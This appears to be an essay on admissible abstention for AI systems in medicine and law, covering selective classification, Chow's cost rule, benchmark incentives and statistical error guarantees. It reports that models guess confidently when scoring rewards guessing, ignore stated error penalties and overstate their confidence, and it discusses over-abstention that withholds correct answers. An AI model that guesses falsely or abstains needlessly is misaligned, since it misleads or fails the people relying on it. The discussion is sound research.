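# Admissible abstention as a requirement for high-liability AI deployment

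## What abstention is and what it costs

An AI system abstains when it withholds an answer or action because that answer or action may be wrong or unsupported. Researchers have studied abstention since the 1950s as a way to make automatic classifiers more reliable. It now also raises legal questions because hospitals, law firms and public authorities use AI in high-liability deployments, where an error can cause serious harm for which someone is legally responsible. Withholding an answer in these deployments can also cause harm.

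In January 2026, for example, the Utah Department of Commerce announced a programme in which an AI system helps renew prescriptions for chronic conditions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The system, built by the health company Doctronic, verifies the patient's identity and checks for contraindications (reasons the patient should not take the drug). It then approves the renewal or, if the case is uncertain, refers it to a clinician (Medical Economics, 2026). A wrong approval could injure the patient, while a needless referral leaves the patient waiting, perhaps without medication, and takes up a physician's time. Fortune (2026) reported that a malpractice policy covers the AI and that, by the company's own figure, the system agrees with human clinicians 99.2% of the time. Taken at face value, that figure means the system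 and clinicians would disagree on about eight renewals in a thousand. Much depends on whether the system refers those eight to a clinician, which the average does not show.

### What counts as abstention

The research literature uses the word "abstention" broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in large language models, defines it as the refusal to answer a query and recognises three grounds for it: the query may be unanswerable, the model may have too little confidence in its answer, or answering may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. In the survey's formal version, each ground gets a score between 0 and 1, and the system abstains completely if any score is zero. Otherwise, the scores are combined using a formula the designer chooses. This is a sensible way to describe a general-purpose chatbot, but it combines grounds that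 need separate treatment when the question is liability.

The most important of these is safety refusal, in which a system declines a request because policy forbids it. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by the reason for declining. A model may refuse a harmful request that it could fulfill, whereas it abstains when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. A chatbot that will not explain how to make a nerve agent is refusing. A renewal system that withholds approval because it cannot tell from the record whether a patient's kidneys still tolerate a drug is abstaining. The two can look identical on the screen, but only abstention is related to the error rate, so a deployer who counts refusals as abstentions may overstate how cautious the system is about making mistakes.

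Hedged and partial answers lie between answering and abstaining. Wen and colleagues give the example of a model that says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a more disciplined version, in which the model makes a vaguer statement instead of leaving the claim out. The method splits a long response into single claims and asks the model for its confidence in each. For each doubtful claim, the model writes increasingly vague versions, ending with no claim at all, and the method keeps the most specific version that meets a set confidence level. A model unsure of Amelia Earhart's exact birthday, 24 July 1897, might still be confident of the month or the year. Across five language models and two benchmarks of long factual text, this did better than deleting the doubtful claims, by up to 35.61% on a standard measure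 of the trade-off between errors and abstention. Vagueness helps less when the output is an action, such as an order to a pharmacy, which must specify a drug and a dose.

Handoff, the passing of an abstained case to a person or another system, is a separate event. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) train models to choose, before attempting a problem, between solving it themselves and delegating it to a stronger system. Abstention and handoff are a single decision there, but a chatbot that replies "I don't know" and stops has abstained without handing anything off. A human's involvement also doesn't prove that the machine abstained. In April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce assured the state's medical board in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a licensed physician was still approving every AI-generated renewal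 before it reached a pharmacy. The physician was supervising all of the system's answers, including those it produced with high confidence.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, gives two reasons why withholding an action is harder than withholding a statement. First, the agent sees only part of its environment, so it may not discover the reason to stop until halfway through the task. Second, many actions are irreversible. A chatbot can correct a false statement in its next message, but an agent cannot undo a payment or a file deletion that way.

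### Abstention and suspended judgment

Philosophers have long discussed suspended judgment, the human counterpart of abstention, which is the attitude of neither believing nor disbelieving a claim. Schuster (2025), in *Abstaining machine learning*, asks how far the comparison holds for classifiers, systems that sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. A dog-breed classifier should abstain on a photograph of a cat because the picture resembles nothing in its training data (outlier abstention). A tumour classifier should abstain when the measurements fall in a region where benign and malignant cases overlap (ambiguity abstention). Schuster matches these to two ways of justifying suspended judgment. An outlier's strangeness is a positive reason to suspend judgment, whereas in ambiguous cases the system abstains only because it has too little ground for either answer.

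Schuster distinguishes two ways of building a system that abstains. In attached abstention, a separate component does the abstaining. Typically the classifier picks an answer, and the added component then checks whether the classifier's certainty exceeds a threshold. In merged abstention, the system learns to abstain as part of learning to classify. Training might assign a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right one and 0.2 to abstaining, so that abstaining is the better choice on inputs where errors are frequent. Schuster argues that only merged systems come close to suspended judgment. A person who suspends judgment on whether a tumour is malignant is responding to that question, whereas an attached system has already answered it and abstains in response to a different question, whether the answer is certain enough.

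She also says that merged systems offer better explanations. She describes an experiment in which Thulasidasan and colleagues scrambled the labels of a tenth of their training images and put a smudge on each of those images. The system learned to abstain on smudged images although nobody had labelled any image as a case for abstention, and a heat map highlighted the smudge as the reason. An attached system can report only that its certainty fell below the threshold.

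Schuster prefers merged systems for these reasons, but attached systems may well be preferable where someone must later justify an abstention to a court or a regulator. An attached system's threshold sits outside the model, so a deployer can write it down in advance and an auditor can compare it with a log. A merged system's learned tendency to abstain is harder to state as a rule, even if a heat map illustrates it well afterwards. The attached system's meagre explanation is still a real drawback for the physician who receives the case, because "certainty below threshold" doesn't indicate what to look at.

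### Coverage and selective risk

The formal theory began with C. K. Chow, whose 1957 and 1970 papers derived the optimal rule for rejecting inputs when the relevant probabilities are fully known, which is to reject an input when the chance of error exceeds a threshold. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), El-Yaniv and Wiener studied what a system can achieve when it must learn from a limited sample. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Geifman and El-Yaniv, extended the approach to modern neural networks, and work such as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies the same definitions to language models.

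Those definitions need two functions. The predictor $f$ assigns an answer to every input. The selector $g$ determines whether the system gives that answer: it does so when $g(x)=1$ and abstains when $g(x)=0$. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss among those cases:

$$\text{coverage} = P(g(X)=1), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\mid g(X)=1].$$

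Here $Y$ is the correct answer and $\ell$ is the loss. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases. On a test set, both quantities can be computed by counting, as in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). With $C$ correct answers and $E$ errors on $N$ questions, coverage is $(C+E)/N$ and selective risk is $E/(C+E)$. A system that always abstains has zero coverage, and its selective risk is undefined because $C+E$ is zero.

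Most selectors use a confidence score, a number attached to each output and meant to rise with its chance of being correct. The system answers when the score reaches a threshold and abstains below it. Raising the threshold normally lowers the error rate but yields fewer answers.

An invented example shows the size of that loss. A system faces 1,000 cases of three kinds, distinguishable by its confidence score. It is 99% reliable on 600 cases, 90% on 300 and 60% on 100, so if it answered them all it would make 6, 30 and 40 errors respectively. Its operator can set the abstention threshold in three places.

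| Rule | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 1,000 cases | 100% | 76 | 7.6% | 0 |
| Answer the 99% and 90% groups | 90% | 36 | 4.0% | 60 |
| Answer only the 99% group | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 330 |

Abstaining on the 100 hardest cases gives up 60 correct answers and avoids 40 errors, or 1.5 correct answers lost for each error avoided. Abstaining on the next 300 gives up 270 correct answers and avoids 30 errors, or nine lost for each error avoided. Whether nine is too many depends on the work. Delaying nine prescription renewals might be acceptable if it prevents one dangerous drug interaction, but withholding nine stroke warnings to avoid one error would be hard to defend. Where the designers meant the system to answer such cases, the lost correct answers count as over-abstention.

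Plotting selective risk at every level of coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. To draw it, one ranks the test cases by confidence, keeps only the most confident one, then the top two, and so on down to the full set, noting the error rate each time. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses this procedure for cervical screening: at each level the system keeps its most confident predictions and defers the rest. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) condenses the whole curve into one number,

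$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 R(c)\,dc \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)},$$

where $R(c)$ is the selective risk at coverage $c$ and $R_{(i)}$ is the error rate among the $i$ most confident cases. Lower is better. In the example the area comes to about 0.020 if errors fall evenly within each group. A score that ranked the cases at random would leave the error rate at 7.6% whatever the coverage, for an area of 0.076.

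*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures systems against an ideal confidence score, which ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. The example system is right on 924 cases, so with an ideal score it could answer 92.4% of all cases without error, and the area under the curve would shrink to about 0.003. With its actual score, it makes 36 errors at 90% coverage. The paper traces such shortfalls to several sources: some inputs do not determine the right answer, so no ranking could sort them; the model may be too weak for the task; the score may put cases in the wrong order; and small test samples or changed conditions after testing add to the gap. The paper also shows that calibration, a common remedy, has little effect on the curve. Engineers often rescale confidence scores so that answers given 90% confidence, for example,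 are right 90% of the time. Rescaling rarely changes the order of the cases, which determines the curve. Calibration does make a threshold mean what it appears to mean, which is useful when the threshold is part of a written rule.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show that the AURC gives so much weight to errors among the most confident answers that an improved system can receive a worse score. Such an error counts toward the error rate at nearly every level of coverage, and raises it most when few other answers are counted. They propose dividing the errors by all cases, answered or not, and call the result generalized risk. For the three rules in the table it is 7.6%, 3.6% and 0.6%. When they averaged generalized risk instead of selective risk over all thresholds, the ranking of competing methods changed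 substantially on five of six data sets. For a single threshold, selective risk is useful to a patient who has just received an answer and wants to know the chance that an answer of this kind is wrong, while generalized risk is useful to a health authority counting injuries across everyone who used the system. Neither figure includes harm to people whose cases the system did not answer.

That omission matters most when a system is required to make no errors at all. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied this requirement under favorable conditions, with noise-free data and a correct rule among the candidates the system can learn. With finitely many candidates, a system can avoid all errors and still answer most inputs, and the share it must reject shrinks as training data grow. This guarantee fails with infinitely many candidates. For linear classifiers, which separate categories with a straight boundary,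 they constructed a distribution of inputs on which a system can avoid all errors only by abstaining on every input.

Someone therefore has to choose a point on the curve, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes three ways to do it. The first assigns a penalty to each abstention and minimises the total loss. The second caps the selective risk and answers as many cases as the cap allows. In the example, a 5% cap leads to 90% coverage when choosing among the three rules. The third sets a minimum coverage and makes the error rate as low as possible within that limit. A minimum of 95% would force the example system to answer half of the cases on which it is only 60% reliable.

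### Two senses of "admissible"

In statistical decision theory, a rule is admissible when no other rule does at least as well in every respect and better in at least one. Abstention rules can be compared this way on coverage and selective risk. Suppose an error in the score led the operator of the example system to answer the 99% and 60% groups and abstain on the 300 cases between them. The system would make 46 errors on 700 answers, a selective risk of 6.6% at 70% coverage. This rule is inadmissible because answering the 99% and 90% groups gives higher coverage and lower risk. All three rules in the table are admissible, because moving from one to another always improves one measure and worsens the other. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe the same idea as a frontier between the combinations of risk and coverage that some learning method can achieve and those that none can.

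This test does little more than eliminate wasteful rules. It cannot rank a rule with 4.0% error at 90% coverage against one with 1.0% error at 60% coverage. If one counts errors over all cases, even a system that never answers passes, because it makes no errors and no rule can make fewer.

The other sense is normative and closer to legal usage, as when a court's rules make evidence admissible. "Admissible abstention" has no settled definition in the literature. As a working definition, an abstention is admissible if a rule declared before deployment allows it, someone can check afterwards whether the rule's trigger was present, and the case goes to a defined next step.

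Each condition blocks a different evasion. Without a rule declared in advance, a deployer could describe any silence as prudence after the fact. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) similarly warns that operators can raise or lower abstention rates by quietly changing the threshold, the scope or the standard of evidence unless outsiders can audit those settings. If nobody can check the trigger, people have to take the deployer's word that the rule is being followed, and without a next step, the person who needed an answer is left without one. Doctronic's public description of the Utah programme, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, declares a rule and names a next step by promising that the AI will pass a case to a physician whenever there is clinical uncertainty or a safety concern. But an outsider could not verify "clinical uncertainty" the way they could verify a logged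 score below a published threshold or a listed drug interaction.

The working definition leaves open what the rule should contain. One view is that the rule should weigh the expected harm of an error against what is lost by abstaining. Another is that it should keep the error rate below a limit that the deployer can establish statistically. A third view requires abstention whenever the system lacks the prescribed evidence or authority, however confident it is. Opponents of all three doubt that abstention should be a requirement.

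## Abstaining when a likely error costs more than silence

On the cost view, an abstention is admissible when it is expected to do less harm than answering. This view counts the harm from needless abstentions as well as from errors. It also explains why the same level of doubt should stop a system in one use and not in another. A 90% chance of being right is enough for recommending a film but may be too low for renewing a blood thinner prescription. The best argument for the view is that no other rule does less harm on average, provided the estimates of harm and probability are accurate.

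### Chow's rule

Chow's rule puts this view into a line of algebra. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs $C$ and an abstention costs $d$. If $p$ is the chance that the answer is right, the expected cost of answering is $(1-p)C$. Abstaining costs $d$ whatever the right answer turns out to be. Answering is therefore at least as cheap as abstaining when

$$(1-p)\,C \le d, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \ge 1-\frac{d}{C}.$$

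The threshold depends only on the ratio of the penalty for abstaining to the penalty for an error. If abstaining carries no penalty, the threshold is 1 and the system should answer only when it is certain. If the two penalties are equal, the threshold is 0 and the system should always answer.

If an error costs 100 and an abstention costs 5 in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the threshold is 0.95. In the 99% group, the expected cost of answering is 1 per case, so the system answers. In the 90% and 60% groups, it is 10 and 40, so the system abstains. The six errors cost 600 and the 400 abstentions cost 2,000, for a total of 2,600. If an abstention costs 20 instead, the threshold falls to 0.80 and the system also answers the 90% group.

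| Rule | Errors | Abstentions | Total cost if $d=5$ | Total cost if $d=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 1,000 cases | 76 | 0 | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| Answer the 99% and 90% groups | 36 | 100 | 4,100 | 5,600 |
| Answer only the 99% group | 6 | 400 | 2,600 | 8,600 |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |

A system that never answers does better than one that always answers when the penalty for abstaining is low. At a penalty of 20, the most cautious of the three working rules does worse than always answering.

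The rule can also account for some errors being worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* sets out a general version in which the system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining. A dose slightly above the right one can then be assigned a smaller loss than a dose ten times too high.

Chow's rule also assigns the same penalty to every abstention, whether the withheld answer was right or wrong. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the user assign a value to each of the four outcomes of giving or withholding a right or wrong answer. Let $a$ be the gain from withholding a wrong answer instead of giving it, and $b$ the gain from giving a right answer instead of withholding it. The system should then answer when $p > a/(a+b)$. In the example, abstaining on the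 90% group breaks even when avoiding one error is worth nine correct answers, since $9/(9+1)=0.9$.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Developers choose and tune language models by their scores on standard tests, most of which implicitly set a penalty for abstaining. A test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. In Chow's terms, $d$ equals $C$, so the threshold is zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this scoring helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence.

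"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. The paper compares producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, when half the candidates are valid and half are random errors. It proves that if a model is calibrated and possible errors far outnumber valid responses, its error rate in producing statements is at least about twice its error rate in judging them. A calibrated model that cannot tell a person's true birthday from the other 364 dates will therefore produce false birthdays.

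Facts of this kind follow no pattern, so the model cannot work them out from other facts. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. This holds even if the training text has no errors and includes many examples of people saying they don't know. Models rarely get country capitals wrong because they appear so often in the training data.

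Later training can teach a model to abstain on such questions, but right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing instead. Some plausible answer must have a chance above zero of being correct, so giving it has an expected score above zero, while "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing is therefore the better choice whatever the model's beliefs about the answer.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. With one point added for each correct answer and one subtracted for each error, the scores per 100 questions would be −56.2 for o4-mini and −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. Under instructions to give a best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%,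 against 20.2% for o4-mini, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from declining more questions rather than from a lack of knowledge.

Kalai and colleagues also examined ten widely used tests from four popular leaderboards. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for example, where models repair real software, admitting uncertainty scores the same as submitting a broken repair. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, under the grading instructions, an admission of ignorance could score 3 or 4 points and a fair reply containing made-up facts 5 or 6. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that adding a few tests of uncertainty will not help while the main tests still reward lucky guesses.

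This matters to hospitals and law firms because they usually buy models that someone else has trained. If accuracy scores guided the training, the model will tend to answer even when it is likely to be wrong, because those scores count an abstention the same as an error.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Test designers have long been able to subtract points for errors. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the use, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. A model that has to guess how the grader weighs errors may therefore lose points for a sensible policy. If the question states the penalty, the model can use it to decide whether to guess or abstain.

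Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error $-L$. Answering has an expected score of $p-(1-p)L$, which is above zero when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. This is Chow's rule on another scale. An abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and an error with penalty $L$ scores $1+L$ points less, so $d/C = 1/(1+L)$. The renewal example, with costs of 5 and 100, corresponds to a penalty of 19. A test can create the same incentive by awarding $t$ points for abstaining and none for an error. Kalai and colleagues used this version because it is easier to explain.

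In their case study, they examined whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. They tested four frontier models on the SimpleQA questions in February 2026. The method was a simple consistency check in which the model answers each question twice independently and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The table gives mean scores without and then with the check.

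| Model | Penalty unstated, $L=0$ | Penalty unstated, $L=1$ | Penalty stated, $L=0$ | Penalty stated, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

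The consistency check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column. A developer who wants a higher leaderboard rank would therefore leave it out, although it reduces errors in all four models. With open rubrics, the check raises every score, including at the higher penalties of 3 and 9. Abstaining is pointless at zero penalty, so the researchers replaced the check there with a prompt that picks the better of the two responses. The third column therefore shows the benefit of a second attempt, and only the fourth shows the benefit of abstaining.

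Stating the penalty helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. Those penalties correspond to thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, which are modest for medicine.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely mention a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to everyday use. This is less of a problem in a high-liability deployment, where the operator can write the threshold into the system's standing instructions. Whether the model follows those instructions matters more there.

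### What models do when told the stakes

In the SimpleQA study, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded much less to penalties for errors. They told models that an error would lose them between 0.1 and 100 points, and tested them on three benchmarks ranging from school mathematics to expert-level questions. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is about 99% sure, but the models still answered almost everything. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

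Wang and colleagues then applied the $L/(1+L)$ threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer should count or be replaced by an abstention. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three benchmarks, this improved all ten models' scores at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Every model still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question, because the threshold was correct but was applied to inflated confidence. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reported 89% confidence on average, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

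The wording of the stakes may account for part of the difference between the two studies. Kalai and colleagues offered credit for abstaining, whereas Wang and colleagues threatened a penalty for errors. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two incentives directly. Its baseline payoffs were +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and it multiplied one payoff at a time by 100. The larger error penalty should have raised GPT-5 mini's confidence threshold for answering from 0.70 to about 0.99, but the share of its answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. The larger reward for abstaining cut that share to 28.5%. Wording is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since Kalai and colleagues saw similar performance in a small trial with penalties.

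GPT-5 mini responded to the reward for abstaining, but not by making the calculation that Chow's rule requires. When abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1, the best policy was never to answer, but the model still gave about two thirds of the correct answers it could produce. Announced payoffs seem to make the model generally more or less cautious without setting a particular threshold for answering.

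I-CALM is a prompt that combines such payoffs with a request for a confidence figure and five short principles about truthfulness and evidence. Zong and colleagues tested it mainly on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. After each abstention, they asked the model for its best guess to see whether it had avoided an error or withheld a correct answer. Without the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. With it, the model answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. It abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and answered 81% of those it would have got right.

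All three parts of the prompt contributed. Removing the payoffs raised coverage to 76% and the share of wrong answers to 43%. Removing the confidence figure reduced coverage to 25%, and many of the lost answers were correct. A plain instruction to admit uncertainty worked inconsistently, and one small model, Llama 3 8B, answered only 0.2% of the questions when given it.

It is fairer to compare the prompt with an external threshold on the model's stated confidence, set to give the same coverage. The prompt did better for Llama (52% wrong answers against 57%), about equally well for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and slightly worse for GPT-5 mini. Prompting can therefore improve the choice of which cases to answer, but an operator cannot predict the resulting threshold from the payoffs in the prompt. Where someone must later prove that the system followed a declared rule for weighing errors against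 abstentions, a separate component should apply the threshold, as in Schuster's attached abstention.

### Who sets the costs

The costs of errors and abstentions are often hard to state. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* notes that the two may come in different physical units. A missed tumour takes years off a patient's life, while a referral takes an hour of a radiologist's time, and people who agree on every fact about a screening programme can still disagree about how to weigh one against the other. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) tries to avoid the problem by replacing cost figures with two limits on how often the system may abstain. Someone still has to choose those limits, presumably with some idea of the costs in mind.

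The harm from a wrong answer or from silence also varies from case to case. Zong and colleagues describe an injured person who asks a friend about the deadline for filing a claim. A friend who has just filed in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the injured person can't afford a lawyer. The harm from silence depends on whether anyone else will answer in time.

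Chow's rule can accommodate an abstention cost that varies by case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a cost $c(x)$ for each case $x$, so if an error costs 1, the system answers only when its probability of being correct is above $1-c(x)$. For example, one hypothetical patient has a month's supply of blood pressure tablets and loses little by waiting for a physician, while another's blood thinner runs out tomorrow. If waiting costs 5 for the first and 20 for the second, and a wrong renewal costs 100 for both, the thresholds are 0.95 and 0.80. If a wrong renewal of the blood thinner is four times as harmful, its threshold is also 0.95.

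This flexibility makes the rule harder to audit, because a deployer could defend almost any decision by choosing a suitable cost afterwards. A schedule of costs fixed before launch would limit this. The deployer could sort cases by drug, remaining supply and available staff, assign costs to each class, and then log each case's class with its score.

A more serious problem is that the deployer usually chooses the costs but does not bear all of them. Suppose that an error does 100 units of harm and a referral costs 5, but few injured patients sue, so the deployer expects to pay only 20 per error. The threshold that minimizes its own expected cost is $1-5/20=0.75$. It would then answer 900 of the 1,000 cases, raising the total cost to everyone from 2,600 to 4,100.

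The bias can also be toward abstaining too often. Suppose the deployer bears the full cost of errors, while patients bear nearly all the cost of waiting. If an abstention costs patients and clinic 20 altogether but the deployer only 0.5, the deployer's best threshold is 0.995 and the system abstains on all 1,000 cases. This costs the deployer 500, but the total cost is 20,000, against 5,600 under the best rule. In both cases the deployer applies Chow's rule correctly but counts only its own costs. The cost view therefore needs figures that cover everyone affected, which is a reason for a regulator or professional body to set or at least approve them.

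### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only if the system has the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule loses this guarantee when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each category can then give a better trade-off between errors and abstentions. If the example system reported 96% confidence on the group where it is right 90% of the time, this six-point error would let those 300 cases past the 0.95 threshold and raise the total cost from 2,600 to 4,100. The log would still record full compliance with the declared rule.

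Calibration removes this fault but is not enough by itself. Subramani and colleagues point out that a confidence score can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between cases, if it always equals the overall accuracy. In the example, that score would be 92.4% for every case. With a threshold of 0.95, the system would abstain on everything, at a cost of 5,000, and with a threshold of 0.80 it would answer everything, at a cost of 7,600. The rule needs calibrated scores that also separate likely errors from likely successes. The title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) casts doubt on whether language models can supply them.

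### The cost ratio behind every threshold

Defenders of the cost view can reply that operators make these judgments even when they don't state them. A threshold $t$ is optimal only if an error is $1/(1-t)$ times as bad as an abstention. A threshold of 0.80 implies that an error is 5 times as bad, 0.95 implies 20 times and 0.99 implies 100 times. An operator who picks 0.99 because it sounds safe has treated an error as 100 times as bad as making a patient wait, perhaps without noticing.

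The same holds for rules that do not specify costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that minimising cost, capping selective risk and setting a minimum coverage all lead to the same kind of optimal policy, which answers when the expected loss is below a threshold, abstains when it is above, and in some cases randomises at the boundary. In the example, a 5% cap on selective risk led the operator to answer 900 cases. That choice minimises total cost only if an error is between 2.5 and 10 times as bad as an abstention. If this range were published, a hospital that considers a wrong renewal fifty times as bad as a referral could see that the rule does not suit it.

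This reply answers the complaint that costs are too contentious to write down, because leaving them out hides the disagreement without resolving it. It answers the worry about self-interest less well, since a deployer can publish a ratio that favours itself. Still, patients, insurers and regulators can dispute a published ratio of 4 to 1 far more easily than a promise to refer uncertain cases.

This cost rule can meet the first two conditions of the working definition because the deployer declares the costs and the threshold in advance, and an auditor can compare the threshold with the logged scores. The next step affects the rule only through $d$, which is small if a physician takes over within minutes and large if the case waits a week. A deployer that cuts its review staff therefore raises $d$ and should lower the threshold or restore the staff.

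The published ratio is also only as accurate as the scores. If answers with a score of 0.95 are right 85% of the time, a deployer that announces a ratio of 20 to 1 is in practice treating an error as less than seven times as bad as an abstention. To hold the deployer to its announced ratio, an outsider needs to know how often answers just above the threshold are right.

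## Abstaining to keep the error rate under a proven limit

On the guarantee view, an abstention is admissible when it follows from a rule that keeps selective risk, the error rate among answered cases, below a stated limit with stated confidence. For example, a hospital might promise that at most 1% of the renewals its system approves are wrong, and support the promise with a test that a system over the limit would pass at most 5% of the time.

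The best argument for this view is that outsiders can check the promise without agreeing on how bad an error or a delay is. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* gave this reason in 2017, with the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Few people could meaningfully quantify the harm of a needless handover. Checking an error limit requires only a sample of answered cases and someone competent to mark them right or wrong. An insurer can also use the limit to price a policy. If a system gives 100,000 answers a year and at most 1% are wrong, the insurer should expect no more than about 1,000 errors. The confidence score doesn't have to be calibrated, because the test counts actual errors. A poor score makes the system abstain more than it needs to, but the limit still holds.

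### From a labelled sample to a threshold

The procedure starts with a calibration set, a sample of labelled cases kept out of training. The deployer runs the finished system on every case and records its confidence score and whether its answer was right. For each candidate threshold, the deployer then counts the $n$ answers the system would have given and the $k$ errors among them. The observed error rate $k/n$ may be low by luck, so the deployer computes an upper confidence bound $b$ by solving

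$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

$\delta$ is the accepted chance that the true error rate exceeds the bound, which is 5% for 95% confidence. The bound $b$ is the error rate at which a sample of $n$ answers would contain $k$ or fewer errors with probability $\delta$. A threshold passes if its bound is no higher than the limit, and the deployer keeps the passing threshold with the highest coverage.

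Testing several thresholds raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. If 20 thresholds all had error rates exactly at the limit and their results were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. The table applies it to the earlier example of 1,000 cases, with three thresholds, 95% confidence overall and a limit of 5%.

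| Rule | Errors among answers | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only the 99% group | 6 of 600 | 1.0% | 2.3% | Yes |
| Answer the 99% and 90% groups | 36 of 900 | 4.0% | 5.6% | No |
| Answer all 1,000 cases | 76 of 1,000 | 7.6% | 9.6% | No |

The system may therefore answer only 60% of cases. Answering 90% would produce an error rate of 4.0%, but 900 answers are too few to rule out a rate above 5%. With 3,000 labelled cases and the same error rates, the upper bound would fall to 4.9% and the system could answer the middle group too. Until then, it withholds 270 correct answers per 1,000 cases because the deployer has too little evidence, even though the system is accurate enough.

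The 2017 paper introduced this procedure for neural networks. Its algorithm finds a threshold by binary search, so a calibration set of 5,000 images requires 13 tests and $\delta$ is divided by 13. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the network misclassified about 6.5% of images when it answered everything. With abstention, the algorithm guaranteed an error rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence, and the network still answered 78.6% of the test images. ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, was harder. With a guaranteed error rate below 2%, the better of two networks answered 25.9% of images, or 59.4% when an answer counted as correct if the right category was among its top five guesses.

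### An average guarantee or a guarantee for one system

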